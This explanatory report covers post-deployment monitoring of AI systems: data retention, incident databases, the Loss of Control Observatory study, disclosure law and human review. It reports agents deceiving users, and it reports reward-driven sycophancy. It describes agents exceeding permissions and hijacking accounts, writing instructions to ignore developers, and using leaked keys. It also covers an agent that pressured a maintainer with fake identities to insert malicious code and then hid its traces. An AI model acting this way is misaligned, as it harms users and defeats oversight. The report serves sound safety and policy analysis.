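Without a central log, an investigator has to rely on traces that people leave elsewhere. Websites that distribute models can count downloads and may know which account made each one. They can also list modified versions that users upload, so a version trained never to refuse biology questions would be visible as soon as someone published it there. These uploads are worth monitoring as a sign of what is in circulation, but the websites' records are a very weak way to find attackers. If a million accounts download a model and ten belong to people planning an attack, only one in 100,000 of the recorded accounts belongs to an attacker. The records also don't show what anyone did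 with the model, and they miss copies that people pass on privately or modify at home.

Cloud providers can see how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how heavily the customer uses them. This could reveal that someone is training a large model. The 2023 proposal suggested checking, for example, a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. Running or adjusting an existing model takes far fewer. A single server with eight chips, rented for the same three months, would provide 0.8% as much computing, and thousands of ordinary businesses rent servers like it. The pattern of use might suggest that a language model is running, but the provider couldn't tell homework about viruses from work on a biological weapon without reading the text.

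**Malware** can contain more specific evidence. A malicious program that uses a model while it runs has to contain instructions for the model, and either the model itself or the address of a service that runs it. An analyst who takes the program apart may find these, and an access key could lead to an account. But if the attacker used a model only to write the program, the finished code may look no different from a person's work. The style of the comments might suggest AI, but the attacker can easily remove the comments.

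Victims' records, or telemetry, show which machines connected, which logins they used and how quickly they acted. A long run of varied actions at machine speed would suggest an agent. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server. An attacker running an open-weight agent from a rented server would leave a trail to the server's owner, who might know the customer but would have no record of the model's reasoning. If the attacker went through other people's hacked computers, the trail might not reach the server's owner.

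Malware and victims' records also become available only after an attack has begun, and only for cyberattacks. If the study-help user runs an open-weight model at home and never connects it to anything, the only trace he leaves may be one download among a million. The next chance to notice him comes when he orders DNA or equipment.

### Confidentiality against evidence

Companies that ask for zero data retention usually have good reasons. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain people may legally read. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it discussed the problem with a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. They generally accepted the security argument for keeping data, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those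 terms. Keeping prompts also creates the risk that hackers will steal them or that a court will order the developer to hand them over.

The best reply is that a trustworthy customer doesn't guarantee a trustworthy user. A bank is very unlikely to design a pathogen, but someone may steal the bank's access key. GTG-50029, the hacktivist whom Anthropic caught, worked for a month using only stolen keys. If the keys' owners had been exempt from retention, he would have been too. Anthropic similarly argues that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. An application maker's exemption can also cover the members of the public who use its application. OpenAI makes exempt customers responsible for their users' conduct, so if the study-help company qualified, only it could keep its students' conversations.

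For individuals, the worry is surveillance. Stein and Dunlop argue that government scanning of people's chats with AI restricts political freedom, particularly as politics becomes more authoritarian. Some application makers already scan chats to find state-backed hackers, and Stein and Dunlop warn that in the extreme this might resemble the much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages. They mention a case for monitoring use only at businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, and suggest that consumer products need stronger privacy protection.

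Businesses can negotiate to keep their prompts out of the logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI has never offered zero data retention on its consumer plans. This difference is hard to justify by risk alone, since a company's agents can take more actions, with access to more systems, than a student with a chat window. It is easier to explain by bargaining power, because a large bank can switch providers, while a student has little influence over the terms.

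Developers who collect less text would lose less evidence if they kept classifier scores, request times and account identifiers, which would be enough to count repeated jailbreak attempts. These records are less revealing than conversations, though not anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite work warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user, even if the agent's identifier revealed nothing.

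### Analysing data without exposing it

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to search stored conversations without letting their staff read them. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the text stays in storage the customer controls, or at OpenAI under encryption keys that only the customer holds. An automated system compares related interactions and gives the customer a full alert. OpenAI receives only the type of risk and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer who thinks the decision was wrong can share the conversations and appeal.

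Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would also check a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Sending alerts to the customer should work well against a stolen key, because a bank's security team, for example, can ask an employee whether he sent those requests at 3 a.m. It works badly if the customer is the attacker. Someone who set up a company to get access would receive the alerts about himself and could learn from them which requests to avoid. OpenAI's design is somewhat better here because OpenAI gets its own signal, but a label such as "biology, high severity" is weak evidence for cutting off a customer who insists that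 he makes vaccines. Both companies reduce the risk by limiting who is eligible.

Linking accounts at different customers is even harder. If one attacker has stolen access keys from a bank and a hospital, the evidence is in two separate stores with different encryption keys. An automated system would have to compare them without revealing anything about either customer to the other or to the developer.

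These systems are new. OpenAI was still testing its version with early customers in August 2026, and by November its documentation listed the system as an option for customers who meet extra technical requirements. Anthropic planned to introduce its own in phases from the autumn. On Bedrock, eligible customers have zero data retention until 31 December 2026, and in November AWS still described the customer-controlled storage as a plan. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement gives a detection rate, so customers and outsiders can't yet tell how many attacks the systems miss because of the privacy protections.

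In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, calls the field "an open area of exploration". The talk covers confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of a chip that the server's operator can't read, and remote attestation, which lets a customer check by cryptography which program is running there. Together they could give a customer better grounds for trust than a promise in a contract. The unsolved problems Tetali lists include appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a developer who discovers a new jailbreak wants to change her monitor within hours, but each change replaces the program her customers had checked, and they would have to decide whether to trust the new one.

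## Incident reports from users, victims and developers

A developer who has no record of a conversation may still hear about it from someone else. A user may post a screenshot of an agent that ignored their instructions, or a victim may find traces of an agent in their systems, as Hugging Face did. Collecting these reports doesn't require a contract with the developer or access to its logs. But a report exists only if someone noticed the problem and chose to report it, and it always comes after the event.

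The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, gathers such reports from social media. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs developed the prototype at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and describe it in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, such as deleting files against instructions or lying about having finished a task.

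### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts from X, formerly Twitter. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. Images and links matter because they can contain a transcript of the user's conversation with the AI. A shared link is hard to fake because it opens the conversation on the developer's site. Anyone can edit a screenshot, but it can show agents working outside a chat window.

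A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, then removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. This left 183,420 posts, or 5.4%. The paper calls these "transcripts", although at this stage they were only posts that might contain evidence.

Next, Claude Opus 4.6 read the text and images of each remaining post and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9, so a well-documented small lie scores higher than an unproven disaster. A separate scale rates harm, from none to catastrophic. A 3 for evidence means that an ordinary error is at least as likely as scheming. A 5 means there is clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour is the more likely explanation, but the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A 9 requires unambiguous, verifiable evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour.

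The 895 posts about real-world use that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would therefore have removed nearly three quarters of the incidents, leaving 182.

### How reliable the scores are

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts with the same rubric. They agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77. This suggests that Claude applies the rubric about as well as a person, though a consensus is easier to agree with than a single reviewer because averaging removes some of each reviewer's quirks.

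The test is much less informative about false alarms. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one in 205 of the posts Claude scored in the main study reached 5. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, about 450 of the 895 reports would be false, and a test of 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. A manual check of a random sample of the 698 incidents would have shown roughly how many were false alarms, but the paper reports no such check. Manual review concentrated on the highest scores and on behaviours of particular interest.

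People also helped remove duplicates. A program grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days. Reviewers had to inspect every group of three or more posts because similar posts could describe different events. One story about an agent deleting a user's emails accounted for 112 posts, while six posts about Claude deleting data described six different events.

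The review appears to have counted some incidents twice. It counted five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents, although the paper's descriptions suggest that two concern the same deleted database and two the same wiped codebase. The database case also appears to be one that made the news in July 2025, before the collection began. Errors like these hardly affect a total of 698, but the count uses the date of each post, which can be months after the event. The paper's software list also includes Claude Opus 4.6 under "Manual review", so it isn't clear how much of the review people did.

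### What users caught

The incident that scored 8 involved OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no explicit request for anything like this.

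Other agents got around limits on their access. After an operator revoked its access to Discord, a chat service, one agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. A Gemini agent that was allowed only to plan changes to some code reportedly started a second agent with permission to make them. The stakes were low in both cases, but a developer watching for loss of control would want to know about them.

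Some incidents did real damage. Claude Code deleted a production system holding two and a half years of students' work, and an Amazon coding agent caused a 13-hour outage at AWS. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the most harmful cases may reflect poor understanding of instructions more than any hidden goal. The difference matters for predicting catastrophe because greater capability should reduce misunderstandings but would make a model with a hidden goal more dangerous.

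The Observatory found no catastrophic scheming, but its method would be bad at finding the most dangerous kind. It relies on users posting about deceptions they have noticed, so it would miss a model that hides its actions well. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that models were behaving better or that they were hiding more. Posts are also nearly useless for detecting deliberate misuse, because the user of the study-help app has no reason to share his conversations about viruses.

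### Testing the 4.9-fold rise

The paper's most striking result is the growth in incidents between the first and last months of collection.

| Measure | 12 October–12 November 2025 | 9 February–12 March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts mentioning AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

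*Figures from Shaffer Shane and colleagues.*

Worse behaviour is only one possible cause of a rise like this. The number of incidents counted depends on four things:

incidents counted = uses of AI × share that go wrong × share of those that users post × share of posts that the method finds

The second and third rows of the table are the paper's controls for posting. If people had simply begun to complain more about AI, incidents should have grown about as fast as complaints, and they grew much faster. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a regression to the daily counts. Without controls, its growth coefficient was 0.013 a day, or about 47% a month. With both kinds of posting included, the coefficient fell to 0.008, or about 27% a month. Over the 120 days between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, that leaves

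e^(0.008 × 120) ≈ 2.6

More posting explains part of the rise, leaving growth of about 2.6 times. Chance is very unlikely to explain the remainder, but the paper does not control for growth in users. Several widely used agents and coding models, including OpenClaw, came out during those months. If people used agents 2.6 times as much in February as in October, that would explain the rest of the rise without any change in how the models behaved.

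The paper has no separate control for press attention either. Removing duplicates stops a viral story from counting 112 times, but readers of that story may recognise the same behaviour in their own agents and post about it, and each of those posts counts as a new incident. They may also learn to attach a screenshot. The share of filtered posts that reached a score of 5 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, which could mean worse behaviour or better evidence. Checking whether the count jumped after each viral story would help to distinguish between the two. The paper does not determine the cause, and says that measuring the models' real tendency to scheme would require knowing the total number of interactions in which they could have schemed.

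The count for July 2026 needs the same caution. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* reports that the Observatory counted over 300 incidents that month, nearly twice as many as in June. But the Observatory had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless its method changed in between, the count must have fallen by about half by June and then recovered, so the July figure alone doesn't establish a record. In July, OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which gave people a new reason to look for misbehaving agents and post about them.

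### What news-based databases miss

Most earlier collections of AI incidents rely on journalists. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news articles. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents they collected. An agent secretly changing its own permissions has little news value unless somebody gets hurt. News-based entries can also take days to months to appear, which is too late for an emergency.

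The OECD monitor also has a problem with counting. A language model wrote the summary and chose the labels for its entry on the July figures, and it filed an article about more than 300 incidents as one "incident". Anyone who measured a trend by counting entries would therefore count all of July's incidents as one. The model also listed injury to people as one of the harms, although the summary doesn't describe any injury. The entry links to the underlying articles, so a reader can check it.

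Journalists find cases that the Observatory would probably miss, though. A lawsuit may reveal a death even if nobody posted a screenshot on X. Professionals often can't post transcripts because of confidentiality, and X has many more programmers than nurses or civil servants. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest adding Reddit and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but this would mostly add more technical users. The news databases or hospitals' own reports would be better sources on AI failures in hospitals.

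### Turning reports into a warning level

A government can collect incidents from several sources and still not know how worried to be. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a way to judge this. Their method, "indications and warning", comes from intelligence agencies, which used it during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements.

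The method starts with indicators, which are behaviours that analysts decide in advance to watch for. The proposal lists seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend) and drift in behaviour over time. An indication is a documented case of one of these behaviours. Analysts match reports to indicators, look for patterns and assign a level.

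| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0: baseline | No indications in research or real use |
| 1: low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3: high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4: severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
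| 5: emergency | Controls and corrections fail, and harm occurs at scale |

*Condensed from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.*

Most of the evidence in the paper comes from experiments, so the Observatory's reports fill a gap. A single report of an agent giving itself extra permissions would be an isolated incident, which is level 2. The Observatory found agents from several companies doing much the same thing, which looks like the consistent pattern that defines level 3.

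Level 4 is harder to apply because the paper doesn't make clear whether meeting one of the level's conditions is enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely said that recovery was impossible. They link this pattern to deception, self-preservation and scheming. If three indicators in one case are enough, this accident at one software company would have put the world at level 4, one step below an emergency. If every condition has to hold, the Observatory's evidence probably supports only level 3. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

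The levels also lack agreed responses. The paper is meant to let companies and governments settle on responses before a threshold is crossed, but it leaves practical measures to later publications. The scheme also relies on words such as "widespread", which is a weakness because growth in the number of agents can make a rare behaviour widespread even if each agent misbehaves no more often than before.

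### What OpenAI discloses, and when

Users and journalists see little of what happens inside a company, so a warning system also depends on what developers publish. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, along with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how to handle it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they need little further work and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

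Each report OpenAI publishes explains what happened, what harm it did, how the company discovered it and what it will do next. OpenAI can publish a report before it has fixed the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases.

Several of the six cases came from training or internal models, where no customer could have seen them. One unreleased model changed the summaries it used to continue its own work. In 27 summaries, it added instructions unrelated to the task, including one for the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered the 18 July incident on 9 August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report. While looking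 for revenue figures, another model searched public code for exposed access keys, used one without permission, and then invented the figures. OpenAI found that case after ten days.

The new deadlines would have made a real difference to the first case. OpenAI published it more than five weeks after discovering it, whereas a deadline of six business days would have expired on 17 August. But the deadlines can't shorten the three weeks that passed before anyone noticed.

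A developer can also report how often a problem occurs, which a collection of posts cannot show. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates exclude any cases the monitors missed. OpenAI warns against treating the six reports themselves as evidence of how common misalignment is.

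The framework followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a post on X quoted by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, the company said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

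Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

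OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki because the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The first reason is reasonable, since the harm was small and investigations take time, but the second is a poor one. Under the indications and warning method, repetition distinguishes a pattern from an isolated incident, so outsiders who hear only about the first case will underestimate the risk.

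The framework makes OpenAI less likely to stay silent like this again, but its staff still decide which cases to publish. According to The Indian Express, the company plans to work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators on more objective criteria, and is developing ways to report incidents to the US government. For now, the best check on its choices is the kind of outside work that exposed the wiki, but that depends on agents leaving public traces and on someone happening to look.

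### What the law requires

Developers must report some incidents by law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission's code of practice is a voluntary way to meet that duty, and its safety chapter sets the deadlines. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already requires developers to report some incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027.

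| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters | From awareness: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The code doesn't require incident reports to be public |
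| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered parameters; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
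| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |
| OpenAI's framework (voluntary) | Misalignment that OpenAI's staff decide to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | The public | A report on each case |

*The last row follows Gulf News and ITPro.*

The European code also covers how developers should look for incidents. They should monitor their own models, make it easy for users and other companies to report problems, and consult outside sources such as police reports, the press, social media and incident databases. A company that has signed the code would therefore have good reason to read the Observatory's posts. When it reports a serious incident, it should include any related pattern of near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but didn't.

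California requires large developers to publish their procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state also lets members of the public report incidents, including users whose agents did something alarming.

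California's definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, so it would require reporting very little of what the Observatory found. It would probably also exclude the 17,000 wiki posts, which hurt nobody. Under the wider European definition, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and a deleted database might count as serious harm to property.

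These limits are sensible for a legal duty, since an agency that received hundreds of reports about deleted files could miss an important one. But early signs of a loss of control are likely to look like the incidents the law leaves out. For now, the public learns about those incidents mostly from users and voluntary disclosures.

The deadlines are also long for an emergency. The shortest general deadline in the European code is two days, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that responders may need information within hours or even minutes. Public posts about an incident can appear that quickly.

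### Joining the records

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should combine the three kinds of information that Stein and Dunlop distinguished: who builds models into products, how people use those products and what harm results. Governments would then use the combined data to decide on specific safeguards. The paper cites the US Food and Drug Administration as a precedent. The agency links data on drugs' effects across the population to individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it.

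Combining the data would reduce the main uncertainty in the Observatory's results. Suppose hosts reported 100 million agent sessions in the first month and 300 million in the last. The Observatory's incidents would then have risen from 0.65 to about 1.06 per million sessions, a 1.6-fold increase instead of a 4.9-fold one. Users posting more often could still explain the remaining increase. To check, a government could ask developers to search a random sample of their logs for the same behaviours, which would also find cases that no user had noticed.

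Stein and colleagues suggest starting with a few figures, such as computing use by industry and region, the number of requests a company declines and the number of accounts it closes. Officials would analyse the answers before deciding what to ask for next. Requests could be voluntary at first, but most of the data would then come from the most cooperative companies, which may not have the most incidents. Compulsory reporting avoids this bias if officials know enough to ask the right questions.

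Stein and colleagues acknowledge that requiring companies to report misuse figures gives them a reason to detect less misuse. A developer that improves its biology classifier may close twice as many accounts as before, and so look more dangerous than a competitor that never checks. A government could reduce this problem by asking each developer to report what share of misuse its monitor catches on a standard test, alongside the number of accounts closed. Published details of misuse can also teach attackers.

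Stein and colleagues expect that it would be difficult to collect usage data at scale from people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, so a government might learn of an incident without knowing how many uses to compare it with.

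## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Most of the Observatory's incidents came to light because a user looked at what an agent had done and thought it was wrong. Developers also pay testers, analysts and reviewers to look, but they can read only a tiny part of the traffic. They first have to notice that something is odd, sometimes before anyone has a name for it. They then have to judge what it means, which depends on who the user is and what else is happening. Finally, they or their managers have to decide whether to act, for example by delaying a product or calling the police, and human review can fail at this step even if the reviewers were right.

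### Testers who felt that something was off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was far from a catastrophe, but it reached many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. The company later explained in unusual detail what its reviewers had thought before the release.

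OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic model update that did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with everyone else's. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI had good test results and only a vague concern from staff, and it released the update.

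The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also added a training reward based on these ratings, and OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to win approval will do well on a measure of approval. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't come from user ratings.

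Staff watched early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A few testers had partly noticed the problem before release, but it took several days of monitoring and a very large number of users to establish it.

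The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call, and has committed to blocking launches over testers' doubts even when the metrics look good. That commitment will be hard to keep. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If testers feel uneasy about every new version, OpenAI can't use their unease to tell which ones are bad.

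### A banned account and no call to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI made no referral because, she wrote, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time.

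Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. According to that report, the shooter's chats described scenes of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI's threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said it avoids over-enforcement because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

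Suppose that one in 1,000 accounts banned for violent content belongs to a future attacker. If OpenAI referred them all, police would investigate 999 other people for each attacker, including novelists and teenagers with morbid tastes. But banned users differ from average users, and a dozen employees wouldn't normally debate calling the police about someone who was only writing fiction.

Which task failed depends on whose version of the review is right. If the reviewers saw no credible plan, they either misjudged the danger or applied a rule that was too narrow. But British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, claims that human reviewers advised notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company didn't follow their advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. If that is true, the reviewers did their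 job and the mistake was the company's decision not to follow their advice. The province still has to prove its claim, and the documents that might settle it are not public. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to contest a privacy regulator's order to produce records about the case.

Nobody can know whether the province is right that a single telephone call could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). Castanet notes that police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, so officers might have had good reason to take a call seriously, but the call might also have told them little that changed what they did. The best argument for a referral is that the police didn't know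 about the chats, and OpenAI's reviewers, who had them, presumably didn't know about the visits.

OpenAI had begun to change its rules before the letter. O'Leary says experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement helped revise the criteria, and some of those experts now help assess difficult cases. Staff can now treat violence as potentially imminent even if the user never mentions a target, means and timing. Under the new rules, she says, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

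Detection failed later in the case, when OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed the shooter's second ChatGPT account. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a Mother Jones investigation alleging that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If the allegation is true, and if those chats came after the June ban, OpenAI's monitors missed evidence much more concrete than a violent scenario.

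A test of imminence is even less suited to biological weapons. The user of the study-help app might be months away from having anything to release, and by the time an attack is imminent he may no longer need the model. Reviewers who wait for a target and a date may therefore find no new evidence in the logs.

### The maintainer who refused

In a July 2026 hacking test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

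In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers or staff who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to pressure one of them. One fake account posed as another human user who endorsed the change, according to a passage of the technical report that Willison quotes. The maintainer refused. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only inside an isolated environment.

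AISI learned of this behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its automated general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, found the malicious code, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents. The maintainer had been suspicious, but this didn't shorten the delay, presumably because the maintainer did not know whose agent it was.

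Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the common failure in the summer's incidents at several organisations was testing without monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. AISI is now adding monitors that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test.

The maintainer had an easier decision than OpenAI's staff did in the other cases. Code stays out of a project until someone approves it, so a maintainer with doubts can withhold approval. At OpenAI, a tester with doubts had to persuade colleagues to hold back an update that had passed its tests, and a worried reviewer had to persuade them to make a call. The maintainer was also judging one proposed change to a familiar project, without several hundred alerts waiting for review.

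| Case | Noticing | Judging context | Deciding to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Some testers sensed a problem; the measured results looked good | Testers did not identify sycophancy | Failed: OpenAI released the update |
| Tumbler Ridge | An automated system flagged the first account; OpenAI missed the second | Disputed | OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police |
| AISI test | The maintainer noticed; AISI's network alert came up to three days after the behaviour began | The maintainer and AISI's staff judged correctly | The maintainer refused the code; AISI ended the runs within an hour |

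*Author's synthesis, drawing on OpenAI, O’Leary, Engadget and AISI.*

As in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI staff had an alert on 27 June and went ahead. Two weeks later, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

One refusal is weak evidence that people will reliably stop such agents. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent can also approach any number of projects. If each maintainer independently had a 95% chance of refusing, an agent that tried 50 projects would have about a 92% chance of getting its code into at least one.

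### Too many alerts

Staying vigilant is harder for someone who reads alerts all day. The best evidence comes from companies' security operations centres. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on how AI might reduce analysts' workload. Researchers found that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large centre were linked to a real attack. At five minutes per alert, an analyst there would read 96 in an eight-hour day and would see one linked to an attack about every 104 working days.

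Ndichu and colleagues give alert fatigue a measurable definition. They track the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the loss of accuracy during a shift:

loss of accuracy at time *t* = accuracy at the start of the shift − accuracy at time *t*

A centre suffers from alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what it can tolerate. Severe cases often involve all three.

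Tired analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming for alerts marked severe, or trusting the severity score that the tool supplies. Each habit saves time but leaves some threats unexamined, and an attacker who learns which alerts look minor can escape notice by triggering only those. It is less certain how much accuracy falls, because the main study that Ndichu and colleagues cite on this point reports analysts' own impressions. Few of the AI remedies covered in the review had been tested in a working centre.

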